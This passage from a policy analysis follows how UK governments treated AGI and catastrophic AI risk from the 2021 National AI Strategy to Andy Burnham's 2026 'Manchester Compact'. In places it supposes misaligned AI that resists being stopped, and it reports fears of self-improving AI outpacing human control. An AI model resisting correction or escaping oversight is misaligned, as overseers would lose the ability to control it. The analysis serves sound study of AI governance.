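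Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries signed the forewords to both the strategy and the plan. They had promised "detailed and measurable plans" before the end of 2021, but most of what they published listed what departments had already done. In *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, Whittaker found it "not straightforward" to match these results to the strategy's actions, though he thought much of the governance work had produced something tangible.

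The table makes that match for the promises closest to the AGI passage.

| What the government promised in 2021 | What it reported in July 2022 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks | Nothing | Whether the work had begun |
| Monitor progress in AI | New baseline data on the size of the UK's AI sector | Any measure of what AI systems can do |
| Set up horizon scanning on AI safety | Nothing | Whether the functions existed |
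| Understand catastrophic risks | Nothing | Any joint work with researchers |
| Treat AI as a top-level security issue | GCHQ was writing internal policy for ethical and lawful AI | Any view on more general AI |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act | The Act was in operation and covered AI companies | Decisions under the Act |
| Set out how defence will develop and use AI | A defence AI strategy and a policy statement on safe and responsible use | Nothing of substance |
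| Support safety through AI theory | A plan to strengthen "fundamental AI" over the next year | The research programme's name, and any link to safety |

The government kept the promises that were easiest to check, though not always on time. In June 2022, about six months late, the Ministry of Defence published its two documents, both about the armed forces' own use of AI. The plan lists the investment Act under talent and investment, not governance, as a way to protect national security "while keeping the UK open for AI business".

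The strategy had promised to publish a review of computing needs within a year. By July the digital department had launched the review but not finished it. To inform it, the Alan Turing Institute had led a separate review of the research infrastructure that AI needs. The institute's review comes close to one part of the promised safety assessment, evaluating "the value of research infrastructure", but the government did not present it as work on safety.

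Officials may still have worked on the items missing from the plan. Some of that work may have been secret or unfinished, and ministers had little reason to dwell on catastrophe in a plan that they said "showcases" action to "unleash AI innovation". Of the missing items, only horizon scanning was overdue, and only by the shorter deadline in the PDF.

The plan's silence on long-term safety is still informative, because the plan covers items as small as an update to a crop map of England and the tax authority's first steps towards an AI strategy. It also includes GCHQ's internal policy, so secrecy did not rule out mentioning work by the security agencies. Most likely, officials had little on long-term safety that they were ready to announce by mid-2022. Written answers to Parliament, or internal papers released under freedom of information law, would be better evidence of what they had done.

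The government promised to update the plan every year, but the plan's publication page lists only the original release in July 2022. Kwarteng and Dorries both left their posts that September, and in February 2023 Rishi Sunak, by then Prime Minister, moved AI policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The updates may have lapsed because of these changes, without anyone deciding to drop them.

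### The Resilience Framework

The strategy had left the review of emerging technologies to a future National Resilience Strategy. In December 2022 the government instead published a Resilience Framework, setting out how it would prepare for emergencies up to 2030. The framework does not name AI as a risk. It refers to "rapid technological change" in general terms and to emerging technologies as worth investing in. It mentions machine learning once, as a tool that could help a crisis data centre link its data sets.

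The framework defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause extreme, widespread or prolonged harm, including significant loss of life. A disaster caused by misaligned AI would fit this definition, but the examples given are the spread of a biological agent, severe flooding and an improvised nuclear device. The framework also divides risks into malicious ones, which involve deliberate human intent to do harm, and non-malicious ones, which have natural or accidental causes. Misaligned AI would presumably count as non-malicious, alongside floods and industrial accidents. Planners would find it an awkward fit because, unlike a flood, it could resist attempts to stop it.

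Two of the reforms could have helped with long-term AI risk. The government promised "clear ownership of all risks, including complex and catastrophic risks", and said that its National Security Risk Assessment would cover some risks over five years rather than two. CSER's 2022 briefing had criticised the earlier arrangements on both points. But a department can only own a risk that the government has identified, and the framework does not show whether the government had identified AI as one.

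CLTR, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, welcomed the framework as a first step. Its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* argued that five years was too short, and that the government should look 15 to 25 years ahead for chronic catastrophic and existential risks. It also asked for extreme risks from AI, climate and biosecurity to feature more prominently, "as originally called for by the Cabinet Office". Penny Mordaunt had named AI when she opened the call for evidence in July 2021, but the framework published seventeen months later did not mention AI.

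The framework's annex on evidence lists *Future Proof* among the reports officials had considered. They evidently knew about the report but left out its warnings about AI, so the fact that an official read it is weak evidence that it shaped any particular policy.

A year later, the UK Government (2023) did mention AI in an update on how it was carrying out the framework. The Deputy Prime Minister's foreword lists "early examples of artificial intelligence being misused" among the past year's dangers, next to cyber-attacks and extreme weather. The concern is about people with bad intentions, not AI systems with the wrong goals.

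### The 2023 White Paper

AGI returned to official policy in March 2023, in the White Paper on regulation that the strategy had promised for early 2022. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposes a central function to identify, assess and monitor AI risks that cut across the work of different regulators. The government named the existential risks from AGI as an example of a severe but "low probability" risk that this function would monitor.

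This wording is stronger than the 2021 sentence in calling the risk existential, where the government had earlier written of "unforeseeable changes", but weaker in describing the risk as improbable. As in 2021, the government gave no estimate or source for its judgement. The White Paper's mention is also as inconspicuous as the strategy's, appearing in a box about coordinating risk assessment, while the ministerial foreword and executive summary discuss safety without using the term AGI.

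The White Paper is also indirect evidence that the government had not yet done what it promised earlier. Eighteen months after promising to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI risk, the government proposed a body to make such assessments. It also proposed central horizon scanning, which the strategy had promised within a year. Officials may have had some informal arrangement in the meantime. But if a working system had existed, the government would probably have described it and built on it, since it said it would use existing activities where it could.

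The purpose of horizon scanning had also changed. In 2021 it was meant to make the government more aware of AI safety. In the White Paper, it would monitor "emerging trends and opportunities", support the AI industry and help identify new risks.

The planned regulation did not suit the problem of non-aligned AGI. The government wanted existing regulators to apply five principles, at first without any new legal duty, "focusing on the use of AI rather than the technology itself". This makes sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice, which a health regulator can judge. But a misaligned system might be dangerous because of goals it acquired in training, before anyone had put it to a particular use. No regulator had AGI in its remit, though the central function could recommend changes to regulators' remits in such a case. The government also said its approach meant "tolerating a certain degree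 of risk", and that it was too soon to decide who should be liable for harm. The New Statesman (2023) called the approach "keenly light touch" and reported concern that regulators would lack the power to curb AI's dangers.

The White Paper also left the future of the AI Council in doubt. In 2021 the government had promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role, but now it said it would review that role as it entered "a new phase".

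CSER noted that the White Paper cited its work, including Whittlestone and Clark's paper on monitoring AI, so this time researchers on extreme risks could point to a documented influence.

### The taskforce, the summit and the institute

The government did far more about advanced AI in the eight months after the White Paper than in the eighteen months before it. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

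The institute can be seen as fulfilling the strategy's promises, since it gave the government its own technical experts, a means of tracking what AI systems could do, and a team working on catastrophic risks, all of which the strategy had discussed. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, also knew of the strategy's AGI passage, because his *State of AI* survey had praised it in 2022. The White Paper is another link, since the strategy had commissioned it and it listed AGI among the risks that government should monitor.

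None of this shows that the passage caused the government's later actions. Hogarth's praise shows only that he had read it. The White Paper's paragraph on AGI does not refer to the passage. The central risk function was a modest proposal for coordinating regulators, not a laboratory for testing models.

Later events explain the timing better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the White Paper, notes that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March", including greater concern about risks to society as a whole. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) described the government's ambition to lead on AI risk as "increasing", although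 they judged the country "inadequately resilient" to those risks. Several of them belonged to CLTR or CSER, so they had good reason to credit earlier policy if they thought it had mattered.

If the 2021 passage had been the main cause, the government would probably have had something to report by July 2022. James Phillips's recollection that ministers paid little attention before the AI boom also suggests that it wasn't. ChatGPT and the companies' warnings therefore look like the main causes. The passage may still have helped a little, because an official who proposed work on catastrophic AI risk in 2023 could say that it was already government policy. A memo or an interview in which someone made that argument would show that it did.

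### Burnham's 2026 statement

As the government learned more about advanced AI, it relied less on the term AGI. In a research paper with five scenarios for 2030, the UK Government argued that a model's dangers depend on its capabilities and how people use it, not on how many human tasks it can match. Frontier models, the most advanced of their time, "could be disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky without being an AGI". On this view, officials can act without first settling when AGI will arrive. If a later document omits the term, that does not necessarily mean they had lost interest in the risk.

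On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a warning that raised a similar concern to the 2021 passage, though he did not use the term either. He told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He feared that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

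In 2021 the government had placed the danger in the long term, but Burnham described a "tipping point" that the world was already approaching. He also had evidence from the government's own specialists, whereas the strategy had relied on a magazine article and a book. He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's directors as telling Burnham that they knew of no method to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They reported that companies were already using AI to develop new models. OpenAI, for example, had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also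 found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
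- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail describes alignment in plain language, with human correction as a safeguard if alignment fails. The 2021 strategy had promised to steer AI towards human aims but had not said how. Burnham's partial answer was to seek agreement between governments and have the institute draft international standards for them to discuss.

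He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself, so a named minister now had some responsibility for the problem. The Prime Minister's Office reported £500 million of new money, in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money would pay for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for better protection of councils, hospitals and schools. The office did not say how much of it was for testing models. The 2021 AGI passage had no budget, which is why Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked for Spending Review money at the time.

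Burnham asked developers to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models. The 2021 passage had included no requests to developers. He had also pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. These were requests rather than requirements, and the guardrails on openness and outside checks would need an agreement that did not yet exist. The only bill in the statement would tighten cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It would protect those services against attackers, including those who use AI, but the statement does not describe any duty in the bill for developers to keep their own models under control.
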